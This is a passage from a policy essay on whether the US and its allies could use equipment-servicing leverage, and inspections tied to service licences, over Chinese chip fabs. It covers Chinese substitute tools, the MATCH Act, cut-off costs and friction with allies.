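Chinese fabs have had years to prepare. According to the Federation's first memo, China became the world's largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2020, and by mid-2024 it accounted for nearly half of recent sales at ASML and Lam. Fabs could use some of these machines for spare parts. For example, a fab with 20 lithography machines might dismantle five to keep the rest running. Second-hand machines could also supply parts, and dry lithography models from the 1990s are still in use around the world.

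Unauthorised parts are also common. ChinaTalk describes suppliers that obtain leaked designs and sell copies, and suggests that the Chinese company RSLaser could replace the light sources from Cymer and Gigaphoton. A copied part may be less reliable, but a fab that has lost official service would probably accept it.

China's own toolmakers could eventually replace whole machines, and they are much closer to this for some steps than for others.

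| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese makers | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching (removing material to form the pattern) | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura | AMEC already had tools for some steps at 28 and 5 nanometres in 2024 |
| Deposition (adding thin layers) | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, Lam | Naura, Piotech | At or near the level advanced chips need, but perhaps slower |
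| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE | Reportedly close to unveiling a 28-nanometre machine in 2024; the step where China is still weakest |

The leverage therefore depends mainly on lithography. According to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years, but a mature fab has more options. At 65 nanometres and above it can use dry machines, which are older, simpler and easier to find second-hand. At 28 nanometres it needs immersion lithography for some layers, so a working Chinese immersion machine would remove most of the remaining leverage. That machine could be slower than ASML's, since 20 wafers an hour would be enough to print the immersion layers for the 400-wafer order in ten days.

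Using this leverage may also make it end sooner. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. ASML has a commercial interest in making this argument, but a September report from outside the lithography business, covered in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026), also found that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, published by CSIS the same month, Wessner (2026) thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and favors combining targeted restrictions with investment in US innovation.

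As with FPGAs, it is hard to know how much of China's progress the controls caused, because the Chinese government was subsidising chipmaking long before 2022. A convincing study would compare tools that foreign firms could no longer sell to China with similar ones they still could, and check whether Chinese makers progressed more in the first group. Even a strong incentive does not guarantee success. China has been unable to buy EUV machines for years, which gives it a strong reason to build its own, yet lithography remains its weakest step.

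Both sides could be right, because the controls may have held back Chinese chipmaking at first while giving fabs a reason to try local tools they would otherwise have ignored. Once a fab has adjusted its process to a Chinese etching tool, it may not switch back even if the rules change. A threat to withdraw servicing would give any fab that took it seriously the same reason to try local tools, even if no one carried it out.

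### Service in exchange for inspection

A licence to service a fab's machines could require the fab to admit inspectors, or to check customers and chip layouts as described earlier. The committee's version of the MATCH Act would suit this better than the original, because officials could grant a licence to a fab that cooperated. However, none of the bill's provisions mention inspection. The controls on an ally's equipment could end if the ally adopted its own controls, but nothing in the text would reward a fab for cooperating.

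Inspectors could start with the lithography machines, because every wafer passes through them many times. Counting exposures would not be enough, because the exposures from a small hidden order could easily pass for test wafers and repeated work. A fab making 40,000 wafers a month, with 12 immersion exposures each, would run 480,000 exposures, and a hidden order of 400 wafers would add 4,800, or 1%.

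Masks would be more revealing, because a new chip needs its own set of several dozen and lithography machines normally identify each mask as they load it. Inspectors could keep a register of approved masks and compare it with the machine's records. They would also need some protection against altered records, since the fab controls the building and everything in it. Toolmakers could have the machine sign its records cryptographically, much as some FPGAs can report which design they have loaded.

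Using service engineers as inspectors would probably be a mistake, even though they already work next to these machines every day. Fabs let the engineers in because they trust them with valuable secrets, and would start to treat them as spies if they also carried out inspections. Separate inspectors from an international body would be easier to justify, particularly if they recorded only what the agreement required.

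The fab would also have to believe that it would keep its service if it complied, and US policy makes that difficult. Washington traded away its 2025 ban on chip design software within six weeks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and predicts something in between. ChinaTalk sees an advantage in having Congress write the rules into law, since no president could then bargain them away. But a law that made refusal of service automatic would also prevent officials from keeping a promise to a fab that let inspectors in.

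Offering China new benefits might work better than threatening to withdraw servicing. China already receives Dutch and Japanese servicing without accepting inspections, so it would regard a new condition as a loss. If the agreement also guaranteed parts for ten years, or allowed sales of machines that the rules now block, Chinese fabs would gain something from signing it. The US and its allies would have to decide whether better oversight of AI chips was worth giving China more chipmaking capacity.

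### What a cut-off would cost

Cars, aircraft, household appliances, medical devices, power supplies and electricity grids all use mature-node chips. A fab that lost equipment servicing would stop making these chips too, and its customers could not quickly move elsewhere because each design is adapted to one foundry's process. In October 2025, China blocked exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, after the Dutch government intervened in the company. The resulting shortage forced Honda to cut car production.

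China could retaliate in other ways, for example by restricting rare earths again. It processes about 90% of the world's supply, according to the Federation's second memo. Cutting off servicing could disrupt factories on both sides, so the threat is hard to make credible over a suspected order of a few hundred wafers. Governments would probably carry it out only after a flagrant or repeated violation, and a fab might count on that.

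Opponents of export controls have warned about side effects since before the first big round. In September 2022, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* argued that restricting older equipment would hurt American firms without doing much damage to Chinese innovation. The Federation's first memo is much more hawkish but reaches a related conclusion. It argues that China already has too many chipmaking tools for export controls on older chips to work alone, and it favors keeping Chinese chips out of the US market through tariffs or bans. Those measures might protect American chipmakers, but they wouldn't give anyone a way to inspect Chinese fabs.

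Allies would bear much of the cost. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Stanciuc says China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, though IO+ gives a more recent figure of about a fifth. The Dutch foreign ministry calls measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners", and the trade minister planned to go to Washington in the second week of December to argue against the bill.

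ChinaTalk compares the dispute with 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and the United States dropped the effort within months. In ChinaTalk's view, the MATCH Act is less likely to cause such a rupture, because talks have gone on for years and ASML's sales are not vital to Dutch security. Supporters of the bill also reasonably complain of unfairness, because American toolmakers have lost servicing work at advanced Chinese fabs that their foreign competitors still do. Such work can bring in up to 25% of a company's income.

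An inspection scheme would need more from allies than a sales ban does. Dutch and Japanese engineers would have to stop work at a fab when it broke the rules and return when it complied, perhaps on evidence their own governments had not collected. Compelling allies is a poor way for the United States to get this cooperation. A joint licensing body, in which all three countries could examine the evidence, would take longer to set up, but a fab would find it harder to exploit disagreements among them.

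### Whom it would bind

Small groups and ordinary companies don't own fabs, so servicing leverage would affect them through the foundries that make their chips. A commercial foundry in China or elsewhere would have good reason to turn down a suspicious order if accepting it could cost $180 million a month. This would help most with foundries that don't already follow US rules, since TSMC and its Western competitors are easier to reach through ordinary law.

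The threat would be much weaker against the Chinese government. Beijing could keep a few machines running with stockpiled parts, reserve one production line for AI chips and compensate the owner for lost business. SMIC and Hua Hong would still want foreign servicing for their commercial lines, and their losses would give Beijing a reason to negotiate. But if Beijing decided that ungoverned AI chips were worth the damage, withdrawing the engineers would come too late to stop the first few hundred wafers.
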